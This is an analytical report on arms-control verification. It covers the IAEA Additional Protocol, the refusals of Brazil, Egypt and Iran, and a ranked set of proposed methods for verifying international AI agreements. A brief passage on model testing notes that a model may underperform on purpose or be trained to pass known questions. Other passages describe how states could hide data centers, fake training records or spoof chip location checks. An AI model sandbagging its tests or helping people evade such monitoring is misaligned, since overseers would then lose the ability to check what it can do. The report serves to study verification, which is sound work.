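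Negotiators discussed the problem in Abu Dhabi that week, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks soon. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was still no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

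On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration contains no limits, inspections or dates. China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each.

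### Reciprocity and exit in small agreements

Rivals accepted this much access partly because each gained the same rights over the other. Egel and Vaynman contrast these direct exchanges with large treaties, in which states promise to follow general standards and get no specific favour from any other member in return. Under New START, for example, Russia opened its bases to American inspectors and could inspect American bases in return. The same rights may be worth more to one side, as Eisenhower's offer showed, but each government risks losing its own access if it refuses a visit.

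Reciprocity can also make an agreement break down. The United States answered Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad with limits on flights over Hawaii, and Russia responded by making fewer airfields available. Each step let one country punish the other without leaving the treaty, but it also reduced what the treaty offered.

New START suggests that states can object more strongly to monitoring than to limits, the reverse of what Bernauer and colleagues found in environmental treaties. Russia said it would keep to the limits for three years after it suspended the treaty and offered to continue for another year, but it would not readmit inspectors. Its fear of helping an enemy during a war may have been sincere. It may also have withheld inspections to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and keeping to the limits was easy if it had no plans to exceed them. Under either explanation,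 the war changed Moscow's view of inspections, though the inspection rules had been the same since 2010.

A small agreement has too few members to withstand such a change. If one member left the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW could continue to inspect the rest. When the United States left the INF Treaty, nothing remained to inspect or enforce. Open Skies had more members, but its value depended so heavily on two of them that it suffered almost as much. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. Better monitoring can help with cheating, but it doesn't enable the other members to stop a government from leaving.

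Egel and Vaynman warn that adding a third power could block a deal that two governments would have made alone, because the third may reject terms the other two accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests easier first steps, such as all three countries announcing missile launches in advance. In the longer term, it raises the possibility of each country voluntarily limiting itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept that limit because it is unlikely to reach it, but the proposal includes no formal verification.

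## Optional extra inspection: the IAEA Additional Protocol

A treaty with many members can subject some of them to more inspection than others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Since 1997 these members have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state that refuses the protocol remains in the NPT under the same ban, so its refusal is better evidence of its attitude to inspections than a refusal to join a whole treaty would be.

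### What basic safeguards cover

Under basic safeguards, formally a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. IAEA inspectors compare each plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits, so that they can quickly detect if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs.

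The IAEA always had a duty to check that states had declared everything. For two decades, however, its inspectors checked only what states had declared, according to *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011) by VERTIC, a British research group. The inspectors assumed that a secret programme would need material or equipment from a declared plant, where they would notice the loss.

Iraq showed that inspections of declared nuclear material could miss undeclared work. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit, and at sites Iraq had never declared. The extent of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

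The IAEA could already request a special inspection if a state gave it inadequate information, and some experts thought it only needed to use this right more often. But a special inspection implies an accusation, as a challenge inspection does. When the IAEA demanded one from North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's members decided to write a standard set of extra duties instead, and its Board of Governors approved the model protocol in May 1997.

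### What the protocol adds

| | Basic safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel research without nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment |
| Where inspectors can go | Mainly agreed points in declared plants | Also any building on a nuclear site and the other places declared |
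| Notice | One day or one week for most routine visits | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | Mainly at declared plants | Also at other places the IAEA chooses |

If a company makes rotor tubes for uranium enrichment centrifuges but has no uranium itself, it has nothing to declare under basic safeguards. Under the protocol, its government must report the workshop and any exports. If inspectors find inconsistencies in the reports, they can ask to visit with a day's notice, though the company can use managed access to hide the tubes' exact design. States must also give inspectors visas valid for at least a year (NTI, 2021), so a host cannot delay a visit by holding up the paperwork.

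Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth or collecting soil, water or plants. A few microscopic particles can show that someone has enriched uranium in a building, even after the equipment is gone. The IAEA may ask to take samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state cannot give access, it must try to meet the IAEA's needs at a nearby location or by other means. The protocol therefore allows much less than inspection "anywhere, anytime", and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was wrong to claim in January 2011 that it would let inspectors "check anything".

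### How many states have accepted each level

According to the IAEA, 182 states had a comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol. The IAEA (2025) reported that the number with both had reached 138 by 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, according to the EU (2026). If nothing else changed, about 184 states now have a comprehensive agreement, and 140 of them (76 percent) also have the protocol. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have protocols of their own.

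Progress has slowed. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) counted 127 states with both levels at the end of 2017, and only about 13 have joined them since. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed four states with neither level at the end of 2024. Guinea and Somalia have since left that list, leaving only Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan.

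The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only for states that have the protocol, and it does not do so as soon as a state accepts it. For 2025, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

### Why Brazil, Argentina and Egypt refuse

Brazil enriches uranium at Resende with centrifuges that its navy developed, and it says the design is a valuable secret. In 2004 it put panels around the machines to keep inspectors from seeing them. The IAEA objected at first, then accepted a compromise that left the centrifuges covered but exposed more of the pipes around them. Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil wanted to hide how much it had copied from European designs.

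VERTIC argues that commercial secrets are no reason to refuse the protocol, because it allows managed access, a provision some Brazilian officials seemed not to understand. The compromise at Resende supports this. But the protocol would also cover centrifuge workshops and research that basic safeguards do not, so Brazil would have more to protect. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

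Brazil and Argentina also argue that they already accept more inspection than most countries. In the 1980s, both had enrichment programmes outside international safeguards, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, alongside the IAEA. A neighbour with its own nuclear experts may be harder to fool than an international team, but ABACC also concentrates on declared material, so it does not replace the protocol's search for undeclared work.

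Brazil's broader objection is to unequal obligations, which better protection for trade secrets would not address. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, quotes a similar statement that it is "not acceptable" to call on other states to accept additional commitments while the nuclear powers neglect their own.

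Egypt will not take on further nuclear commitments while Israel stays outside the NPT, much as it refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria, by contrast, probably had something to hide. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged to have very likely been a secret reactor. The EU (2026) was still urging Syria's new government to conclude a protocol in September 2026. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

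VERTIC also argues on legal grounds that the protocol only spells out what members owe under the NPT, so it is not really optional. Governments have repeatedly said otherwise. The NPT's members called joining the protocol "the sovereign decision of any state" in 2010, and the IAEA's General Conference used almost the same words in 2023.

### The American protocol and its exclusion

The NPT does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. The United States nevertheless signed an Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. It accepted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies, and can use it to keep the IAEA away from activities with direct national security significance and from places and information connected with them.

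Unlike the American power to refuse chemical weapons inspections, the exclusion breaks no agreement, because the IAEA accepted it in advance. It also does little harm to verification, since the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors are not looking for a hidden bomb programme. American companies still have to file reports and receive some visits, which brings their treatment closer to that of their competitors in Germany or Japan.

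The exclusion does not address Brazil's complaint. According to Rockwood, a non-nuclear-weapon state that wants a protocol must accept every measure in the Model Additional Protocol, while each nuclear-weapon state chooses which measures to apply to itself.

### What a refusal reveals

If states with nothing to hide join first, the IAEA will spend much of its effort on countries that were never likely to cheat. Those countries can still have significant nuclear activities to inspect. According to VERTIC, 55 of the 62 non-nuclear-weapon states with such activities (89 percent) had signed a protocol by March 2011, compared with about two thirds of all NPT members. Many of the members that had not signed were small countries that may have lacked the staff or the urgency to act. Much of the gap in participation between the two levels of inspection is therefore weak evidence that intrusiveness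 deters states.

States with something to hide sometimes join too. When South Korea prepared its first declaration under the protocol in 2004, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Iran accepted the protocol in 2003 under heavy foreign pressure.

A state's refusal of the protocol is a good reason to look more closely, but most refusers may be innocent. VERTIC therefore goes too far in saying other countries will conclude that refusing states "are worried about what the IAEA will find". Suppose 60 countries have nuclear plants and four of them hide weapons work. Three of those four refuse the protocol, and so do seven honest countries for political or commercial reasons. Three of the ten refusers are then cheating (30 percent), compared with one of the 50 countries that accept it (2 percent).

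Selection also affects the evidence on the protocol's burdens. Rockwood surveyed 20 states that had joined, and they reported extra work, especially at the start, including new laws, staff and training, but said the benefits were greater. Almost all said the IAEA visited less often afterwards, since it can reduce routine checks once it is confident that a country has no secret programme. This could encourage other states to join, but the survey did not include any that had refused, and those states may expect heavier burdens.

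### Attempts to make the protocol a condition of supply

Countries that export nuclear technology could refuse to sell it to states without the protocol. Most of these exporters coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus and includes Brazil and Argentina. The G8, a group of large economies, endorsed the condition at its summits for several years. But VERTIC found that in early 2011 some G8 members were considering sales to states that openly refused the protocol, such as Egypt.

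In June 2011 the suppliers agreed on a narrower rule that covers only technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. A buyer must have the protocol in force or, for the time being, belong to a regional system of nuclear accounting that the IAEA's board has approved. This alternative let Brazil and Argentina qualify through ABACC. The group set no similar condition for reactors or their fuel.

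Some suppliers have required the protocol on their own. Australia made it a condition for selling uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states, and the United States required the United Arab Emirates to bring it into force before American companies could export nuclear equipment there. But Russia began building Egypt's first nuclear power station in 2022 without requiring it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Russia wants every state to adopt the protocol but opposes making it mandatory. A buyer that dislikes one supplier's terms can therefore go to another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules bind almost every exporter, so they put more pressure on states to join.

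### Iran and the security cost of inspection

Iran has started and stopped applying the protocol twice without ever ratifying it. It first applied the protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, Iran resumed in 2016 under a nuclear deal with six major powers, and the deal also provided for ratification. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol again in February 2021. Iran evidently treated deeper inspection as something it could offer and withdraw in bargaining.

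Iran was therefore under only basic safeguards when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) reports that Iran then accused the IAEA of revealing information that let Israel strike. Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025) reports a different charge from Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had made the attacks easier by helping to bring about a politically motivated resolution. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June, the day before the first strikes.

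No public evidence shows that the IAEA passed secret data to Israel, which had its own spies in Iran. The main targets, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, had been public knowledge for years. Iran also says the attackers hit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had never visited it, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is. If Iran is right, the attackers are very unlikely to have learned its location from inspections.

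Even so, inspection can help an attacker without any leak. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day of the first attack, and says that some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. By the IAEA's yardstick, this is enough for about ten nuclear bombs if enriched further. The IAEA writes such reports so that governments know how much material a country has, but a hostile government can also use them to decide when to strike and to learn what its attacks missed.

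The IAEA's published replies have dealt mainly with the law and access. Grossi said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (September 2025), he described his efforts to address Iran's concerns and restore cooperation. The IAEA (2026) said it was ready to take Iran's security worries into account within the existing agreement.

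| Date | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | They stop work on 13 June and leave by the end of the month |
| July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| September–November 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree on procedures in Cairo, and inspectors return to many undamaged facilities; Iran ends the agreement on 20 November |
| February 2026 | They stop again after new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February |
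| June and September 2026 | They visit the Bushehr nuclear power station |
| November 2026 | Iran refuses to discuss their return while the United States threatens to attack |

Newsday (2026) reports that before the second round of attacks, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station under construction. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026) is therefore wrong that inspectors had made only one visit since June 2025. But inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. They also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so even before the war the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had.

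In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that war had made inspections impossible, that treaty law excuses a state in such circumstances, and that the IAEA itself had stopped work first. He did not repeat the charge of leaked data. The danger is real, since the spring attacks damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. But inspectors still visited Bushehr in June, which makes it harder to argue that they could not visit any other site.

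The board reported Iran to the Security Council that September, after holding off since June 2025 to give Iran more time, as the UK government (2026) explains. In November Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American threats ended. It also asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Insider's *AP* (2026), a Russian summary of an Associated Press report. The IAEA later that month proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the NPT, which would end Iran's duty to accept even basic safeguards.

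## Proposed ways of verifying AI agreements, ranked by intrusiveness and acceptability

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check whether states are keeping an AI agreement, and many borrow from treaties on missiles, chemicals and uranium. An inspector could count the chips in a data center much as IAEA staff count and weigh nuclear material. But a count does not show what the chips are calculating, and the tools that could show it risk exposing the most valuable secrets of companies and governments.

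### The ranking and its basis

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they need. National technical means need no permission from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods, such as visits, need that state's consent. Hardware-dependent methods need an agreement about how companies make chips. These categories show who could block a method, but they don't show how much it would reveal.

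The table ranks each method separately on intrusiveness (1 is the least intrusive) and acceptability (1 is the most acceptable). Intrusiveness depends on how much access a method needs and, above all, on what it reveals besides whether the host is complying. Acceptability depends on whether governments or companies already accept something similar, whether a rival's people or equipment would enter the site, and whether the host could recover from a leak.

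Some of the intrusiveness ranks follow *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which rates ten checks on exported chips. It rates document checks and remote location checks as non-invasive, video checks as relatively invasive, and visits as invasive. The other intrusiveness ranks, and all the acceptability ranks, are judgments based on precedent.

The last column comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that some innovation is needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times cover both design and introduction. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001,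 so a "high" rating does not mean that governments would agree to the method.

| Method | Intrusiveness | Acceptability | What it could expose | Works with existing chips? | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, thermal and power-grid observation | 1 | 1 | Location and size of large sites | Yes | Satellites: high, under 1 year |
| Customs and chip-sales records | 2 | 2 | Customers and orders | Yes | Financial records: high, under 1 year |
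| Declarations | 3 | 3 | A full list of sites | Yes | High, under 1 year |
| Chip registries | 4 | 4 | Who owns which chips, and where | Yes | High, under 1 year |
| Chip location checks | 5 | 5 | Rough location of each chip | Some, with weak security | High, 2–4 years |
| Whistleblower channels and staff interviews | 6 | 9 | Anything an employee knows | Yes | High, under 1 year |
| Visits to data centers | 7 | 7 | Layout, equipment and security | Yes | Counting chips: high, under 1 year |
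| Permanent equipment at data centers | 8 | 8 | Patterns of use | Mostly | Gates: high, under 2 years; sensors: high, 1–3 years |
| Tests of models | 9 | 6 | What a model can do | Yes, but secure testing may need new chips | Developer's own tests: high, under 1 year; secure outside tests: medium, 1–4 years |
| Inspection of training records | 10 | 10 | How a developer trained its model | Yes, but secure checking may need new chips | Keeping records: high, under 1 year; checking them: medium, 1–5 years |
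| Access to weights and code | 11 | 12 | The model itself | Yes | Code review: medium, 1–2 years |
| Resident inspectors | 12 | 11 | Whatever they see over months or years | Yes | Not rated separately |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) groups 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research by their target, such as covert projects or declared chips. It then sorts the mechanisms in each group by priority, informally weighing benefits, such as effectiveness, against drawbacks, such as lost privacy. This is useful for deciding what to develop first, but it can give the same priority to a method that works badly and an effective one that no government would accept.

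### How small a data center outsiders can find

Satellites can find large data centers mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this changes with the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings, so it stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

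The main evidence for this limit comes from Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could help identify data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern. Outsiders also need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records. Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible but unproven. None of these observations shows whether chips are training a model.

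A government that wanted to cheat could put its data center underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or build next to a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Wasil and colleagues say developers used to train the most powerful systems of 2024.

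Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about remote detection. They think it might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but an agreement should rely mainly on tracking the chips. The disagreement is partly about concealment, since the 10,000-chip limit applies to a site that nobody has tried to hide.

Remote observation is the easiest method to accept because it exposes little that a rival could not already photograph, and because the observed state cannot refuse it. An agreement could still strengthen it with a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and sensors, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows from earlier arms treaties.

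### Following the chips

**Customs and sales records** can show who owns chips, but are less useful for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites in public sources, so governments with access to customs files could probably find more.

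Records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, and resales make the records less reliable. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. People can also forge documents or buy through shell companies. For these reasons, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low.

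Sellers and cloud companies might object that the records reveal their customers and the size of orders. The US government already collects export filings but keeps them confidential to protect business and national security. A treaty would have to specify whether another government could see such records.

**Declarations** give inspectors a list to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might register every data center that uses more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. But satellites reliably find only sites of 10 megawatts or more, so a government could leave a 2-megawatt site off its list with little risk of detection by satellite. Armed forces would be most likely to object, because an enemy could use a full list of important data centers to choose targets. In 1963, American officials thought the Soviet Union had a similar fear about inspections.

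**Chip registries** go further than declarations by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, and updating the record after every sale. New chips would be fairly easy to enter, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has tracked them centrally. A registry also misses any chip whose owner never reports it.

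Avellar and Grunewald propose testing a registry by recalling chips at random. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and send it back. If a company had secretly resold 200 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 50 chips chosen at random would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one that is missing. The burden on the company would be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One American computing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips a year because of hardware faults.

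A cheating owner might send a different chip with the right serial number, so embassy staff would need training and equipment to detect the swap. Rivals would probably also want to send their chips somewhere neutral rather than to each other's embassies.

**Chip location checks** estimate how far a chip could be from a server at a known location by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Beijing would need about 45 milliseconds. A late answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow or someone may have delayed the message.

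Each chip signs its answer with a secret key to show that the answer came from that chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. The check also cannot find a chip in a warehouse or one that its owner keeps off the network, as a military laboratory might.

Avellar and Grunewald consider location checks highly effective and possible within about a year. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have already built a rough prototype on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald mainly want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher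 and Thiergart want a check that can withstand a government that has physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on cheating. A system that is ready for use against smugglers may therefore not be ready to verify a treaty.

Location checks reveal only roughly where a chip is, but a foreign buyer may suspect that they do more. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that it may be extremely difficult to prove that a new function on an advanced chip has no hidden purpose. Outsiders cannot easily follow how a company designs and makes the chip, and they cannot examine the whole finished chip without destroying it.

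### What employees can reveal

Employees can report almost any violation, including a secret data center, a false training record or a hidden model. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three Merrill Lynch insiders shared $83 million after the bank agreed to pay $415 million. Scher and Thiergart suggest asylum for people who report a violation of an AI agreement, and interviews in neutral places for staff who do not come forward on their own.

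Informants may be wrong, biased or too frightened to talk. A government can also keep a secret project small and cut its staff off from outsiders, so informants are probably least useful in the countries where other states need them most. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Harack and colleagues would use staff-based checks only to supplement other methods, because such checks may be unreliable and can leak secrets, though states could set them up quickly.

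Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among national technical means, since a foreign government can reward an informant without the host's consent. Interviews require that consent. The table ranks whistleblowers and interviews together as only moderately intrusive, because no foreigner has to enter a site, but puts them ninth for acceptability. One reason is that an inspected company can cover a machine but cannot control what an employee says in a private interview. Governments may also regard a foreign reward as recruiting spies, as Iran's reaction to the American reward for nuclear information suggests.

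Whistleblower protection under a country's own laws is easier to accept. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the EU's existing protections cover people who report breaches of the act, and someone who reports to a European regulator does not pass secrets to a rival state.

### Visits, cameras and resident inspectors

Visiting inspectors can count chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. These checks work with existing hardware, but they cannot show what the chips were used for before the visit. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a banned training run. Inspectors who visited only declared sites would also miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq.

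Inspectors can even get the count wrong during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check them on arrival and test whether the equipment works.

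The number of sites is another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the OPCW's planned rate of 200 industrial inspections a year, inspectors would need about two to seven years to visit each of the larger sites once, and 50 to 150 years to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts. Many of these data centers have no AI chips, so a good registry would shorten the list. But developers are learning to spread training across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that they might combine sites with as few as 5,000 chips for a large training run.

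A company would worry that site visits could reveal how it arranges and cools its machines, and a government would worry that visitors could find weak points in the site's security. Visits rank seventh for acceptability because the chemical and nuclear treaties have made factory inspections familiar. Video tours are a cheaper and less intrusive substitute. The inspector tells an employee with a camera where to walk, which rack to open and what code to hold up. These instructions make it harder to show a recording or an AI-generated fake.

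**Permanent equipment**, such as cameras, monitored gates, and sensors for power use and network traffic, can monitor a site between visits. Cameras can detect someone removing chips or changing the cables. Network equipment can also limit what the chips can do. Training one model on thousands of chips requires them to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a small group can answer users' questions on its own. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything outside, an arrangement inspectors could confirm without reading any code. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years. However, it could interfere with permitted services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

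Avellar and Grunewald consider fixed cameras less invasive than visits, because strangers enter only to install them. The table ranks permanent equipment as more intrusive than visits because it also includes sensors, which could reveal when a company starts a big project or how busy its services are. Rivals would also fear that the equipment contained a hidden transmitter. Harack and colleagues think this fear is easier to address for simple devices in the network than for new functions on the chips, because the two sides could build the devices together or test them. They think such devices might take only several months to develop and install, but say the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are uncertain.

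**Resident inspectors** could notice a change as it happened and follow up immediately. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspectors at data centers, though not always permanent ones. But support among researchers is weak evidence of what governments would accept.

The INF Treaty is better evidence, but its resident inspectors worked at the factory gate and could not go inside. A similar team outside a data center could check every truck for chips, but would learn less than its rank in the table suggests. Inspectors working inside would gradually get to know the staff, routines and security. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the inspectors' contact with their home country. This would reduce leaks, but it would make the job harder to fill and make it harder for the inspectors' own government to supervise them.

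### Looking at the models themselves

Tests of a model can show whether it has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into a computer network. The tester has to know that the developer supplied the right model and not a weaker one. The model may also perform badly on purpose. Even if the developer is honest, a test may miss an ability only because the tester asked in the wrong way. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American group where Scher and Thiergart did their study, says that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI campaigns for an agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of verification.

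Tests rank ninth for intrusiveness but sixth for acceptability, because the developer can keep the weights and let outsiders only put questions to the model. Scher and Thiergart note that some AI regulations already include outside evaluations. Tests of military models would be harder to accept, because a rival would learn what the models can do and where they fail. The tester also has to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

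**Training records** can show how much computing a developer used, and for what. The most detailed records include the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights, enough for someone else to repeat the training. Inspectors could use the records to account for a data center's computing time. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 6.8 million, the 400,000 left unexplained are too few for a banned training run that needs a million. But three such data centers would have 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across data centers.

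Developers could already keep such records on existing hardware. Verifying them is harder, because a developer can doctor its logs or present one large training run as several small ones. A second data center could check the records by repeating parts of the training, with safeguards to hide the contents so that the company doesn't reveal its method. Scher and Thiergart rate this check as medium feasibility because both sides would have to trust the second data center. A record listing only the type and size of each job would expose much less, but they think a government could probably fake it.

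**Access to weights and code** is the most intrusive method. Reading the code shows an inspector what a program is meant to do, though Wasil and colleagues note that developers can change or hide software quickly. With the weights, an inspector can examine the model without relying on the developer to run it. Scher and Thiergart do not consider code review especially difficult technically, but they say that in some possible futures such information could be comparable in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons.

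Handing over a copy of a model ranks below resident inspectors for acceptability because, if the copy leaks, the company cannot take it back the way it could redesign a lock that an inspector had seen. Rivals have also accepted resident inspectors before, at missile plants. None of the treaties on missiles, chemicals or uranium required a state to hand over a complete working copy of what it was protecting.

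### Whether physical access can replace better technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For example, if chips cannot yet report their location securely, inspectors can count them and install cameras. According to MIRI's summary, states could start inspections almost immediately. Harack and colleagues, however, judge that states could not verify rules on what data centers compute today, but could after five years of serious effort.

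The two reports rest on different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume governments alarmed enough to admit inspectors to places they would normally close. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover even that work. Under the second assumption, a method that exposes the secret work fails, however well it detects violations.

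They also have different tasks in mind. Physical access is a good substitute when inspectors need to check where chips are, how many there are or whether someone has moved them, but it works poorly for checking what the chips are computing, because inspectors can learn that only by seeing more of the code, data or weights. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, extra access raises both the chance of detection and the security cost, so it may make a deal impossible. Scher and Thiergart partly accept this, since they say most of the methods in their report still need years of research.

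Inspectors can check whether chips are switched on without any new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. An inspector can confirm a shutdown by looking at the power supply and would learn almost nothing about the model. But a shutdown stops permitted work, including services that hospitals or businesses may depend on, so it suits an emergency better than a long agreement.

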